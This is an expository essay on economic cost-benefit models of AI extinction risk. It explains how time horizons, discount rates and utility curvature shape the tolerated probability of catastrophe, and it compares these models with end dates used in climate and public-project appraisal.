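# Time horizons and the value of survival in cost-benefit models of AI catastrophe

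## How these models weigh AI against extinction

Cost-benefit analysis compares a policy's benefits and costs in a common unit. Since 2023, several economists and philosophers have applied it to advanced AI, where the potential benefits and costs are both very large. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) considers AI that raises growth in consumption per person to 10% a year, against about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. This AI may also halve death rates, and it carries some probability of killing everyone. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner 2026) studies machines that do every economically valuable task better than people, and tries growth rates from 5% to 40% a year. Jones aims to find which assumptions most affect whether AI development should stop, and doesn't offer an exact answer because nobody can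 measure the inputs precisely.

One such assumption is how much of the future to count. The size of the loss from extinction depends on how many of the lost years a model includes and how much each is worth. Some models add up welfare forever, while others stop when everyone now alive has died.

### The decision rule

Write V(without) for the value of the future if society forgoes AI, and V(with) for its value if society adopts AI and survives. Extinction has a value of zero. A planner who wants the highest expected value goes ahead if

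(1 − risk) × V(with) > V(without).

The tolerated risk is the highest one-time probability of extinction at which going ahead is still the better choice. At that point the two sides are equal, which gives

tolerated risk = 1 − V(without) / V(with).

Suppose the future is worth 100 units without AI and 125 with it. The tolerated risk is then 1 − 100/125, or 20%, because an 80% chance of 125 units has an expected value of 100.

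Jones derives the cutoff in this form, and Growiec and Prettner use the same comparison for the case where a misaligned AI kills everyone at once. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the comparison in years of life instead of utility in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

The rule simplifies by setting the utility of death to zero. Jones describes this as a free normalization, since any other number would do, but it means a year of life must have positive utility or nobody would prefer it to death. The rule simplifies the timing too, by assuming that the catastrophe happens as soon as AI is adopted. Growiec and Prettner also model later extinction dates and gradually increasing dangers, which lower the value of the future with AI.

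A more contested simplification is that the world without AI is safe. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object that if any risky technology already exists, further development can also reduce danger, for instance by bringing protective technologies sooner. In the rule, a danger that AI would remove lowers V(without) and so raises the tolerated risk.

The planner in Jones's model treats a 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of 10% of the population as equally bad, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people feel otherwise, and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs.

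Related studies take the arrival of AI as given and examine how much to spend on making it safer. Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) and Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* are the main examples. Spending passes the simplest version of their test if the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the value of what the catastrophe would destroy, exceeds the cost. This test depends on the absolute value of the future, whereas the go-ahead rule uses only a ratio of two values.

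### Yearly utility and its curvature

Each V is a sum of yearly utilities, where utility is a numerical measure of how good a year is for a person. Economists assume that it rises with consumption by smaller and smaller steps. How fast the steps shrink is the curvature, written γ here throughout (Growiec and Prettner, and Jones in the 2025 paper, write θ). Jones uses the standard form

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1,

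where c is consumption per person and ū is a constant that fixes how good life is compared with death.

With γ = 1, the logarithmic case, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility has no upper limit. With γ above 1, the gains shrink so quickly that utility is bounded, approaching a ceiling of ū in Jones's formula. The table applies the formula to richer societies, with today's consumption set at 1 and today's utility at 6, the level in Jones's calibration.

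| Consumption (today = 1) | γ = 1 (log) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 6.90 | 6.50 |
| 100 | 10.61 | 6.99 | 6.50 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 7.00 | 6.50 |

With γ = 2, even infinite wealth makes a year of life only one sixth better than a year today. With log utility, a hundredfold rise in consumption makes a year of life 77% better, and further growth makes it better still.

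Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at a minimum subsistence level of consumption, and for γ above 1 it has a ceiling of 1/(γ − 1). The remaining room for improvement therefore depends on how far above subsistence people already live, whereas in Jones's version it depends on what people will pay to avoid death. Growiec and Prettner try values of γ from 0.7 to 2 and prefer those above 1, which fit most estimates of how individuals behave. Bostrom's curvature parameter is separate from γ as used here and describes how quickly extra years of life lose value to someone who already expects many.

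### The value of a year of life

Jones's figure of 6 comes from the value of a statistical life, the sum that people will pay for small cuts in the risk of death, expressed per death avoided. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they pay $10 million in total and prevent one death on average. According to Shulman and Thornley, researchers estimate these sums by asking people directly or by observing what they pay for bike helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

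Jones values the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at $10 million, or $250,000 a year. His calibration puts US consumption per person at around $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. If γ, which measures the curvature of utility, is 1 or more, that multiple rises as people get richer. When consumption doubles, it rises from 6 to 6.7 under log utility (γ = 1) and to 13 with γ = 2. Rich people with strongly curved utility therefore gain little from more growth compared with what they would lose by dying.

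These sums reflect choices about very small risks to individuals. All the models that use them depend on extrapolating from those choices to a sizeable risk that everyone dies together.

### The effective discount rate

To add up years, an author has to decide how much a later year weighs against an earlier one. Pure time preference, ρ, is the rate at which welfare gets less weight only because it comes later. Other things change the total as well. Births add people who will enjoy the later years, and deaths take people away. In *The A.I. Dilemma* the effective discount rate is therefore

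r = ρ − b + m,

with b the birth rate and m the death rate. At baseline ρ − b is 1% and m is 1%, so r is 2% a year.

Background risk, the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than the AI decision under study, adds to r just as mortality does. Growiec and Prettner note that a constant yearly risk makes eventual extinction certain and gives humanity an expected lifespan of one divided by that risk, or 1,000 years at 0.1% a year.

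The same discount rate can mean different things in two papers because authors include different factors in it. Growiec and Prettner use rates from 0.2% to 5%, which the reader may take as including or excluding population growth. Bostrom uses the discount rate only for pure time preference and accounts for mortality separately. With a 3% discount rate and a death rate of 1 in 40 a year before AI, a future year in his model loses weight at 5.5% annually. Shulman and Thornley adopt the rates that US agencies use, which range from 2% to 7% and are based partly on opportunity cost (what the money could earn elsewhere).

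### Horizon, continuation value and terminal value

The horizon, H, is the last date whose welfare enters the total, and it may be infinite. For a stream of one unit a year, the present value up to the horizon is the annuity factor:

A(r,H) = (1 − e^(−rH)) / r.

With an infinite horizon, A(r,H) becomes 1/r. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a summary of Jones's work for non-economists, explains that this term scales up one year's welfare to stand for the whole future. The factor is 20 at a discount rate of 5% and 100 at 1%. If r is zero, A(r,H) equals H, so an infinite horizon gives an infinite total.

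Any long future splits at a date H into two parts:

total value = value up to H + e^(−rH) × continuation value at H.

The continuation value is the value at date H of everything that follows if civilization survives. An author can calculate it year by year, as the infinite-horizon models in effect do, or truncate the model, which sets it to zero so that nothing after H counts. A third option is to use a terminal value, a single number that stands for everything after H. Jones does this in the 2025 paper, later a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*. The explicit count there covers one period of about ten years, with the extinction risk at its end, and the terminal value covers the rest of a person's life. That value is based on $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption per person.

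### How much of the total lies in the tail

A constant stream is worth 1/r in total, and the part after year H is worth e^(−rH)/r, so the share of value beyond year H is e^(−rH). The next table gives this share for three rates from Growiec and Prettner's range and for Jones's baseline of 2%.

| Effective discount rate | Value of 1 a year for 100 years | For 1,000 years | For ever | Share beyond 100 years | Share beyond 1,000 years |
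|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 31.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 5% | almost 0 |
| 2% | 43.2 | 50.0 | 50 | 14% | almost 0 |
| 1% | 63.2 | 100.0 | 100 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.2% | 90.6 | 432 | 500 | 82% | 14% |

At a 3% discount rate, the first century contains about 95% of the value of an endless, constant stream of benefits. Reaching the same share takes about 300 years at 1% and 1,500 years at 0.2%. A finite horizon also limits the effect of the discount rate. Lowering the rate from 1% to 0.2% multiplies the value of the endless stream by five, but the value of its first century by only 1.4.

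These shares assume that yearly utility is constant. If a society keeps getting richer and its utility has no ceiling, more of the value lies in the distant future. With Jones's starting value of 6, growth of 10% a year and a discount rate of 1%, the share beyond a century is 60% under log utility, so the simple formula's 37% is an underestimate. The formula is still a good guide when utility is bounded. With γ = 2 the share stays at 37%, because yearly utility reaches its ceiling within a few decades and is nearly flat afterwards.

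Truncation shortens both futures in the decision rule, the one with AI and the one without, and changes the tolerated risk only if it changes their ratio. A large tail share therefore does not by itself mean that the horizon has a large effect on that risk.

### What the main models count

The models differ in whose welfare they include as well as in their dates. Bostrom adopts a person-affecting perspective, which considers only the interests of people who already exist, rather than an impersonal one, which also includes everyone who might be born later. Shulman and Thornley count US citizens and give a separate figure for those alive today. Their decade is the period in which the catastrophe might happen, but the loss they attach to each death covers decades of remaining life, because the value of a statistical life already includes those years.

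*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) avoids the question by measuring the value of AI services to customers over two or five years and reporting the probability of catastrophe alongside it, without converting one into the other. This approach needs no continuation value, but it also does not determine how much risk to tolerate.

| Model | Whose welfare | Explicit count | What stands for later years | Yearly discounting |
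|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, *The A.I. Dilemma* | Everyone alive at each date, including people born later | Infinite | Nothing left over | 2% effective rate at baseline |
| Jones, 2025 paper | People now alive; an optional term for later generations, zero at baseline | One period of about ten years | A lump sum based on $10 million per life | About 1% |
| Growiec and Prettner | Humanity as a whole | Infinite | Nothing left over | 0.2% to 5% |
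| Bostrom | People now alive | Their remaining lives: 40 years on average without AI, about 1,400 with it | Zero | None in the simplest version; 3% as the medium rate |
| Shulman and Thornley | US citizens, with a separate figure for those alive today | A decade of catastrophe risk | The value of a statistical life, for each death | 7% in the cautious case, 3% in the central one |

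## When the length of the future cancels out

*The A.I. Dilemma* contains two models. In the simpler one, how much extinction risk society should accept does not depend on how long the future is. Jones has society choose how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g, and each year brings a probability δ of human extinction. When society switches the AI off, the growth and the danger stop.

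Jones then removes time from the problem by letting all the growth and all the risk happen at once. Choosing T = 40 is therefore like a single draw. Either everyone dies today, or everyone moves immediately to the consumption level that 40 years of growth would have produced and stays there for ever. With c₀ as today's consumption,

consumption of survivors: c = c₀ × e^(gT)

probability of survival: e^(−δT).

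N people who each enjoy utility u(c) every year for ever have a total welfare of (N/ρ) × u(c). The rate ρ does the work of the effective discount rate here, because Jones treats any constant population growth as already subtracted from it. Society picks the T that maximizes

expected welfare = e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

### The same factor in the gain and the loss

One more year of AI brings a probability δ of losing the whole future, and it raises consumption by the fraction g in every year of that future. Jones expresses both in years of consumption:

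loss = δ × (N/ρ) × v(c)

gain = g × (N/ρ).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption, about 6 in the United States today. Formally it is u(c) / (u′(c) × c), where u′(c) is the utility from one more unit of consumption. Society should keep the AI running as long as the gain exceeds the loss, and stop at the consumption level c* where the two are equal. N/ρ multiplies both sides and drops out, which leaves

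v(c*) = g/δ.

A summary of Jones's lecture at Markus' Academy (2023), a Princeton lecture series, states that the solution depends on neither the population nor the discount rate.

A finite horizon cancels out in the same way. If the count stops at year H, the annuity factor A(ρ,H) replaces 1/ρ in both the loss and the gain. The table shows this for the first year of AI, with 10% growth and a 1% risk. The last two columns are in years of consumption per person.

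| Years counted | Discount rate | Annuity factor | Loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 9.1 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 2% | 43.2 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| For ever | 2% | 50 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| For ever | 0.2% | 500 | 30 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 1,000 | 60 | 100 |

The loss is 60% of the gain in every row. A planner who looks ten years ahead and one who looks a thousand years ahead therefore make the same decision about AI, even though their estimates of the loss from extinction differ by a factor of about 110. The comparison fails only for an endless future with no discounting, because the gain and the loss are both infinite and have no ratio.

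The tolerated risk also doesn't depend on the length of the future. For a jump from c₀ to c, it is 1 − u(c₀)/u(c), because the annuity factor appears in the value of both futures and cancels out.

### What the rule recommends

Jones assumes growth of 10% a year and tries yearly extinction risks of 1% and 2%, which he describes as "completely made up". At a 1% risk, the ratio of growth to risk (g/δ) is 10, so the AI should run until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, compared with six today.

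With log utility (γ = 1), the value of a year of life is 6 + log c, where c is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when log c is 4, or when consumption has risen 55-fold, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. The probability of surviving those 40 years at a 1% annual risk is e^(−0.4), or 67%. For comparison, US output per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), notes that it only doubled in the past 40 years.

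With γ = 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1. It reaches 10 once consumption has risen 57%, which takes four and a half years.

| Curvature γ | Consumption of survivors (today = 1) | Years of AI at 1% yearly risk | Total chance of extinction | Years of AI at 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 54.6 | 40 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% | 0 |

In later lecture slides, Jones (2025) illustrates the drop from the first row to the others by saying that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television.

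The 33% is the risk at the best run length, and it is lower than the tolerated risk for the same gain in consumption. Log utility rises from 6 to 10 when consumption grows 55-fold, so the tolerated risk is 1 − 6/10, or 40%. For the 57% gain with γ = 2, the tolerated risk is just under 6%.

At a yearly risk of 2%, g/δ is only 5, and a year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on. For every γ, the break-even risk is one sixth of the growth rate, or 1.67% a year at 10% growth. Jones considers both 1% and 2% well within the range of uncertainty, so under log utility the model's optimal period of AI use can be anywhere from zero to 40 years.

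Lowering AI's yearly extinction risk can also raise the total risk, because the AI is then worth running for longer. Under log utility, if the yearly risk is 0.5%, it is best to run the AI for 140 years, which carries a 50% chance of extinction. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total risk approaches 63%. With γ = 2, the total risk never exceeds about 5.4% at any yearly risk.

Wealth matters in this model even though the horizon does not. Jones points out that poorer people should be more willing to gamble, since extra consumption is worth more to them. If everyone has the same log utility function, a person who consumes less than about $15,000 a year would want some use of AI even at a 2% yearly risk, while the average American, who consumes $40,000, would not. With γ = 2, the threshold is about $34,000.

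### When the gain and the loss cover different years

The horizon cancels only if the gain in consumption is permanent, so that the higher consumption and the threatened lives fill exactly the same years. Suppose instead that consumption fell back to today's level after 40 years. With log utility, 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the best run would last 31 years at a discount rate of 5%. At 2% it would be zero, because nearly half of the discounted future comes after the gain ends, and extinction would destroy that half too.

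The gain also has to arrive at the same time as the risk. If survivors had to wait ten years for their higher consumption, it would be best to run the AI for 27 years at a 2% discount rate but for only one year at 5%. A higher discount rate therefore favours AI when the gain is temporary and counts against it when the gain is delayed.

Finally, the cancellation requires that AI not change how long people live. If AI lowers the death rate, the effective discount rate falls in the future with AI, so the annuity factors differ between the two futures and no longer cancel. Jones's second model includes this effect. A constant background risk of extinction would cancel along with the discount rate, but only if AI left that risk unchanged.

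Extra people are a different matter from longer lives. Houlden considers an AI that makes the population grow at a rate n while it runs, perhaps through medical advances, settlement of other planets or digital minds. The rule becomes

v(c*) = g/(δ − n).

Population growth is subtracted from the extinction risk, because both change the expected number of people alive. The discount rate still cancels, since the additional people arrive at once and the population stays at its new size. With log utility and a 1% yearly risk, population growth of 0.5% increases the best run from 40 years to 140, which carries a 75% chance of extinction. If population growth is at least as large as the extinction risk, another year of AI is always worth the risk. Houlden compares this to a notorious problem with maximizing expected value, which recommends accepting a 50-50 gamble between extinction and slightly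 more than double the total welfare every time it is offered.

### Growth without AI

In Jones's simple model, all growth comes from AI, and consumption stays flat once society switches it off. Houlden instead assumes that the economy grows at 2% a year whenever AI is not running, and lets both the risk and the growth unfold over time. The results change most with 10% growth under AI, a 1% yearly risk and a discount rate of about 5%. In that case, the optimal time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15, and the total chance of extinction falls from 31% to 14%. The 37-year figure differs from Jones's 40 because Houlden approximates log utility with γ = 1.01.

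Letting events unfold over time would not be enough to bring the discount rate back. When society considers switching the AI off, the years it has already run are in the past, and one more year puts at risk the same remaining future that it would enrich. The growth without AI is what breaks the cancellation. Houlden finds the best runs numerically, but with log utility there is an exact rule. If g₀ is the growth rate without AI,

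v(c*) = (g − g₀)/δ − g₀/ρ.

The first term shrinks because AI now adds 8 percentage points of growth instead of 10. The second term appears because extinction would destroy a future that was going to get richer anyway. At a 5% discount rate, the average future year, with each year weighted by its discount factor, is 20 years away, and 2% growth over 20 years adds 0.4 to log consumption. At a 1% rate, the average year is 100 years away, and the same growth rate adds 2.

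| Discount rate | Best run, no growth without AI | Best run, 2% growth without AI | Chance of extinction in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 years | 16 years | 15% |
| 3% | 40 years | 13 years | 12% |
| 2% | 40 years | 10 years | 10% |
| 1% | 40 years | 0 | 0% |

AI's smaller growth advantage accounts for 20 years of the reduction in every row. The rest depends on the discount rate and is 4 years at 5% but 20 years at 1%.

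The horizon also matters again, mainly at low discount rates. If the planner in the last row counted only the next 100 years, the best run would be about 12 years instead of zero, because the distant, much richer years that make extinction such a large loss would be left out. At a 5% discount rate, the best run stays at 16 years with the same 100-year limit.

With γ = 2, Jones's run of four and a half years disappears unless the discount rate is above 7%. Houlden nevertheless describes the overall effect of this extension as modest. That is fair when AI produces 30% growth a year, because such fast growth makes people so rich that a further 2% a year adds little to their welfare. At a 5% discount rate and with log utility, the best run then falls only from 80 years to 72. The description is less fair at 10% growth, the rate Jones uses, where the best run falls by more than half.

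### Pausing before deployment

Houlden also studies a pause, during which researchers make AI safer while the economy grows at 2%. A pause makes the discount rate matter more directly, since society gives up fast growth now for a lower risk later. In the main example, AI would bring 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk, and a six-month pause lowers that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. Society then runs the AI for longer in every case, but welfare rises only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause reduces risk by the larger amount. The biggest improvement is 3.27% of the discounted value of the future. In the other cases, the harm from delay outweighs the benefit of added safety, with losses of around 0.4%.

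In the last exercise, society chooses how long to pause, and the yearly risk falls by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. At the slower rate, a five-year pause lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.6%, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27%. The post originally reported that a pause was worthwhile only if risk fell quickly and either curvature or the discount rate was low. In August 2025, Houlden announced an error in the code used to calculate the optimal pauses. The code had found solutions that were better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall. With new code, pausing is optimal in more cases. Houlden left the original table in the post, and that table understates how often a pause is worthwhile.

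## Stopping the count at a fixed date

Stopping the count at a fixed date makes no difference in Jones's simple model, because it shrinks the gain from AI and the loss from extinction in the same proportion. The date does matter in Jones's second model, where an economy without AI keeps growing at 2% a year and the risk of extinction comes all at once, when AI is adopted, instead of building up over time.

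The second model includes a case that Jones calls a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite on the day society adopts AI. No economic gain could be larger or arrive sooner, so this case is a good test of how the end date affects the tolerated risk. The calculations below assume that AI does not change death rates, because an AI that also lengthened lives would justify much larger risks.

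### The cutoff for unlimited consumption

Take curvature γ = 2 and a year of life worth six years' consumption. With today's consumption set at 1, yearly utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. After a singularity, everyone has a utility of 7 from the first day. Without AI, consumption after t years is e^(0.02t), so

yearly utility without AI = 7 − e^(−0.02t).

The shortfall from the ceiling starts at 1 and halves about every 35 years, as ordinary growth makes people richer. Over an endless future with an effective discount rate r, the two totals are

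V(with) = 7/r

V(without) = 7/r − 1/(r + 0.02).

Putting these into the decision rule gives

tolerated risk = 1 − V(without)/V(with) = (1/7) × r/(r + 0.02).

At Jones's baseline rate of 2%, the last fraction is one half, so the tolerated risk is 1/14, or 7.1%. Jones's general formula covers any curvature above 1, any value v for a year of life and any growth rate g₀ without AI:

tolerated risk = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r).

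The first factor is the risk people would accept if their living standards would otherwise stay at today's level forever. With γ = 2, it is 1/7, or 14.3%. The second factor reduces this figure because ordinary growth would eventually bring most of the same improvement. With γ = 3, the factors are 1/13 and 1/3, and their product, the tolerated risk, is only 2.6%.

The discount rate appears only in the second factor. A lower rate gives more weight to distant years, when people would have been rich even without AI. AI adds little to the value of those years, but extinction would eliminate all of it. When Jones lowers the effective rate from 2% to 0.55%, the tolerated risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as the rate does. Jones connects this limit with William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which argues for giving great weight to future generations.

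### The same gamble with an end date

To stop the count at year H, replace each endless sum with the annuity factor up to that year:

tolerated risk = A(r + 0.02, H) / (7 × A(r, H)).

The numerator is the gain from having unlimited wealth immediately, and the denominator is the value of the years that extinction would destroy. For a century at 2%, the gain is 24.5 and the loss is 7 × 43.2, or 303, which gives 8.1%. The figures in the table are new calculations from this formula, except those for counts with no end date at 2% and at zero, which match Jones's results.

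| Effective discount rate | Count stops after 100 years | After 1,000 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| 0.2% | 6.4% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 0% | 6.2% | 0.7% | 0 |

At a 2% discount rate, the end date hardly matters. Extending the count from a century to forever lowers the tolerated risk by one percentage point, and nearly all of that change comes from the second and third centuries. At 0.2%, the same extension cuts the tolerated risk to about a fifth. Without discounting, the tolerated risk keeps falling as the horizon H grows, and beyond a few centuries it is close to 7/H.

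The end date matters more than the choice between low discount rates. For a planner who counts only the next century, cutting the rate from 0.2% to zero changes the tolerated risk by 0.2 percentage points. Keeping the rate at 0.2% and extending the count from a century to eternity changes it by five percentage points.

Stopping the count at a fixed date can also undo most of the effect of a low discount rate. With no end date, lowering the rate from 2% to 0.2% reduces the tolerated risk by 5.8 percentage points. Stopping after a century raises it by 5.1 points at the lower rate. Either a high discount rate or an early end date keeps the tolerated risk above 6%, and it falls to around 1% only when the rate is low and the horizon is long.

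Stopping the count after 100 years thus makes the choice of discount rate matter much less. In a survey that Drupp and colleagues published in 2018, economists' views on the right rate of pure time preference had a mean of 1.1%, a median of 0.5% and a most common value of zero. In Jones's model, the effective rate equals the rate of pure time preference if births balance deaths. With no end date, these three rates then produce tolerated risks of 5.1%, 2.9% and zero. Over a century, they produce 7.3%, 6.7% and 6.2%, which narrows the spread from 5.1 percentage points to 1.1.

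Whether the end date changes a decision depends on the actual risk of extinction. If a planner does not discount and the risk is 5%, adopting AI passes the test only if the count stops within about 133 years. At a 1% risk, the cutoff is about 714 years. With a 2% discount rate, adoption passes at every horizon for both risks, and the end date can change the result only for risks between 7.1% and 14.3%.

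### Slower growth and unbounded utility

The same pattern appears if AI brings 10% growth instead of an instant leap to infinite wealth. With γ still at 2, the tolerated risk at a 2% discount rate is 5.5% over a century and 4.9% over an infinite horizon. At a 0.2% discount rate, it is 4.9% over a century and 1.0% over an infinite horizon. Raising γ to 3 lowers all the figures for the singularity, but extending the horizon from a century to infinity still reduces the tolerated risk only from 3.0% to 2.6% at the 2% rate, compared with a fall from 2.0% to 0.4% at the 0.2% rate.

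The pattern depends on utility having a ceiling. Under log utility, the advantage of permanent 10% growth over 2% growth widens every year, so counting more years raises the tolerated risk. At a discount rate of 0.2%, the tolerated risk is 36% if the count stops after a century and 71% if it never stops.

Those distant gains require growth that is hard to take literally, since 500 years of 10% growth would multiply consumption by about 5 × 10²¹. Stopping the count after a century therefore favors less caution about AI if utility is bounded and more caution if it is unbounded.

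### End dates in climate economics

Governments have long faced the same choice when they appraise policies with distant effects, most often with climate change. The Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government, estimated climate damages with a model that ran to 2200 and added a residual term for all later years. That term mattered a great deal because the review used a rate of pure time preference of only 0.1%.

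Yohe (2006), in *Some thoughts on the damage estimates presented in the Stern Review*, approximated the Review's average damage paths and repeated the calculation at several discount rates. The table shows the broadest case, which includes catastrophes, a more sensitive climate and harms outside markets. It expresses damage as an equivalent permanent percentage cut in consumption per person. The last column excludes the share that Yohe attributes to the years after 2200.

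| Pure time preference | Damage over all years | Share from after 2200 | Damage without that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.7% | 55% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 3.7% | 19% | 3.0% |
| 2% | 1.8% | 8% | 1.7% |
| 3% | 1.1% | 1% | 1.1% |

When all years are counted, the estimate at the lowest discount rate is almost ten times the estimate at the highest. When the count stops almost two centuries from now, it is a little over four times as large. The end date therefore removes much of the difference that the discount rate makes here too, though less of it than a 100-year limit removes in Jones's model.

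The 55% figure looks low as a share of the discounted total. A constant stream discounted at 0.1% a year would have 82% of its value after 2200, and climate damages rise over time. The figure may measure how far the estimate would fall if the count stopped in 2200, and the last column is based on that reading.

Yohe also objects that the Review counts costs and damage over different periods. Its estimate of the cost of cutting emissions stops at 2050, while about half of its estimated damage occurs after 2200. Meeting a climate target would still cost money after 2050, so the comparison understates the cost of action. A model of AI would make a similar mistake if it counted the gains from faster growth for ever but the loss from extinction only over present lifetimes. Using the same end date for both would at least avoid this inconsistency.

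### The US count to 2300

American agencies chose a later date, 2300, for the social cost of carbon, the estimated harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's report on its 2023 estimates, EPA (2024), a federal working group decided in 2010 to run three climate models to that year, including the economist William Nordhaus's DICE, to include the "vast majority" of discounted damages.

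The scenarios the group used ended in 2100, so it extended them by assuming that population growth would decline in a straight line to zero by 2200, and that growth in income per person would do the same by 2300. For the 2023 estimates, the agency switched to projections from Resources for the Future, a research institute. Ten demographers reviewed the population figures, and ten economists forecast growth for 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300.

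The agency kept 2300 as the end date but claimed more modestly that this covered the "majority" of discounted damages. It counted later damages as zero and acknowledged that including them would raise the estimates. In its models, the discounted damage from a tonne of emissions peaks before 2100, then declines steadily and is still falling when the count stops.

This approach follows a general rule for US regulators. Under the 2003 edition of Circular A-4, the White House's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, agencies were to choose an end date far enough away to include all the significant effects of a regulation. Under the 2023 edition, they were to include all the important effects "to the extent feasible". Neither edition sets a number of years, because the right date depends on how quickly the discounted effects shrink.

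The losses from extinction in later years shrink no faster than the discount rate, since each lost year is at least as good as the one before. One way to apply the American rule to Jones's singularity is to extend the count until the tolerated risk is within 10% of its value with no end date. That takes about 115 years at a 2% discount rate and about 1,200 years at 0.2%. With no discounting, no finite date is enough. A 300-year count, roughly the American practice, would give tolerated risks of 7.2% at the 2% rate, 2.9% at 0.2% and 2.4% at zero. An end date that works for carbon can therefore overstate the tolerated risk of extinction more than twofold when the discount rate is very low.

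These rates are not directly comparable with those in climate policy, because Jones's rate applies to welfare, while the American climate rates apply to money and include an allowance for future people being richer. With near-term rates of 2.5%, 2% and 1.5%, the EPA estimated the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at about $120, $190 and $340. All three estimates count harm only up to 2300, so the choice of discount rate can still change the result greatly when the count is long but finite.

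Critics of these models have cited the same sensitivity. Frei, Dayaratna and Gae (2025), in *Calculating the “Social Cost of Carbon” with the GIVE Model*, re-ran one of the agency's three damage models for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They report that its results are highly sensitive to both the time horizon and the discount rate, and they advise lawmakers not to use such models. With a constant discount rate, their average estimate for 2020 is $697 a tonne at 2% and $28 at 5%.

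The complaints about the discount rate and the end date overlap less than they seem to. Frei and colleagues argue for a 7% rate, the long-run return on American shares. At that rate, less than 0.1% of the value of a constant stream of benefits comes after the first century, so someone who accepted it would have little reason to worry about the end date. At a low rate, the end date does affect the estimate, but modelers could keep the estimate and show how much it varies by publishing results for several end dates.

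### Shorter counts for ordinary projects

Most public projects have much nearer end dates. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraisal, suggests ten years for many proposals and up to 60 for buildings and infrastructure. If an asset outlasts the appraisal period, analysts can add its residual value, a small terminal value. The standard discount rate starts at 3.5% and falls in steps to 1% after 300 years. At these rates, a little under a fifth of the present value of an endless constant stream of benefits comes from after year 60.

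Stopping the count at a fixed date works well for a road or a hospital, because the asset wears out and analysts can estimate the price of what remains. A surviving civilization has no resale value, and most of its worth may lie in the years after that date.

### Why growth theory can often ignore the end date

Economists who study saving and investment have a stronger reason than convenience for stopping the count at a fixed date. In many problems, the best choice today is almost the same whether the plan ends in 60 years or 6,000. They call this the turnpike property, after the American word for a toll motorway. On a long journey, it is best to join the motorway early and leave it only near the destination, wherever the trip begins or ends.

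A planner who decides each year how much to consume and how much to invest behaves similarly. In *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, Faulwasser and Grüne (2020) explain that the best paths for different starting points and horizons approach the same steady state, stay near it most of the time and may leave it towards the end. They trace early observations of this pattern to economic problems that Frank Ramsey studied in 1928 and John von Neumann in 1938. The survey *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (2025) quotes a classic statement that steady growth is worthwhile in the middle stages "no matter where we start, and where we desire to end up".

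*The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (2012) describes an "early turnpike" result, in which a path that starts near the steady state stays close to it until a fixed number of years before the end. Moving the cutoff a century later therefore lengthens the middle of the path but barely changes the first few years. Truncation distorts the final years, however, because a planner who places no value on what follows will stop investing and consume the remaining capital.

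Modellers have simple ways to limit the distortion caused by stopping at a fixed date. The published code for the 2016 version of DICE runs for 500 years in five-year steps and fixes the saving rate over the last ten steps, which prevents a final burst of consumption. The remaining distortion is small and too distant to have much effect on the choices that matter to policymakers today.

A small growth model makes the point exactly. Suppose that capital wears out every ten years, that output rises with the cube root of capital and that utility is logarithmic. There is no discounting. If n more decades follow the present one, the best share of output to save now is

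share saved = (a + a² + … + aⁿ) / (1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ), with a = 1/3.

The next table compares this share with the tolerated risk of extinction in Jones's singularity, also without discounting.

| Years counted | Share of output saved in the first decade | Tolerated risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30.8% | 10.7% |
| 60 | 33.2% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 33.3% | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 33.3% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 33.3% | 0.07% |

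A planner who counts 60 years saves almost exactly as much as one who counts 10,000, but the extinction risks they tolerate differ by a factor of more than 100. Neither calculation includes discounting, so discounting cannot explain why saving barely changes.

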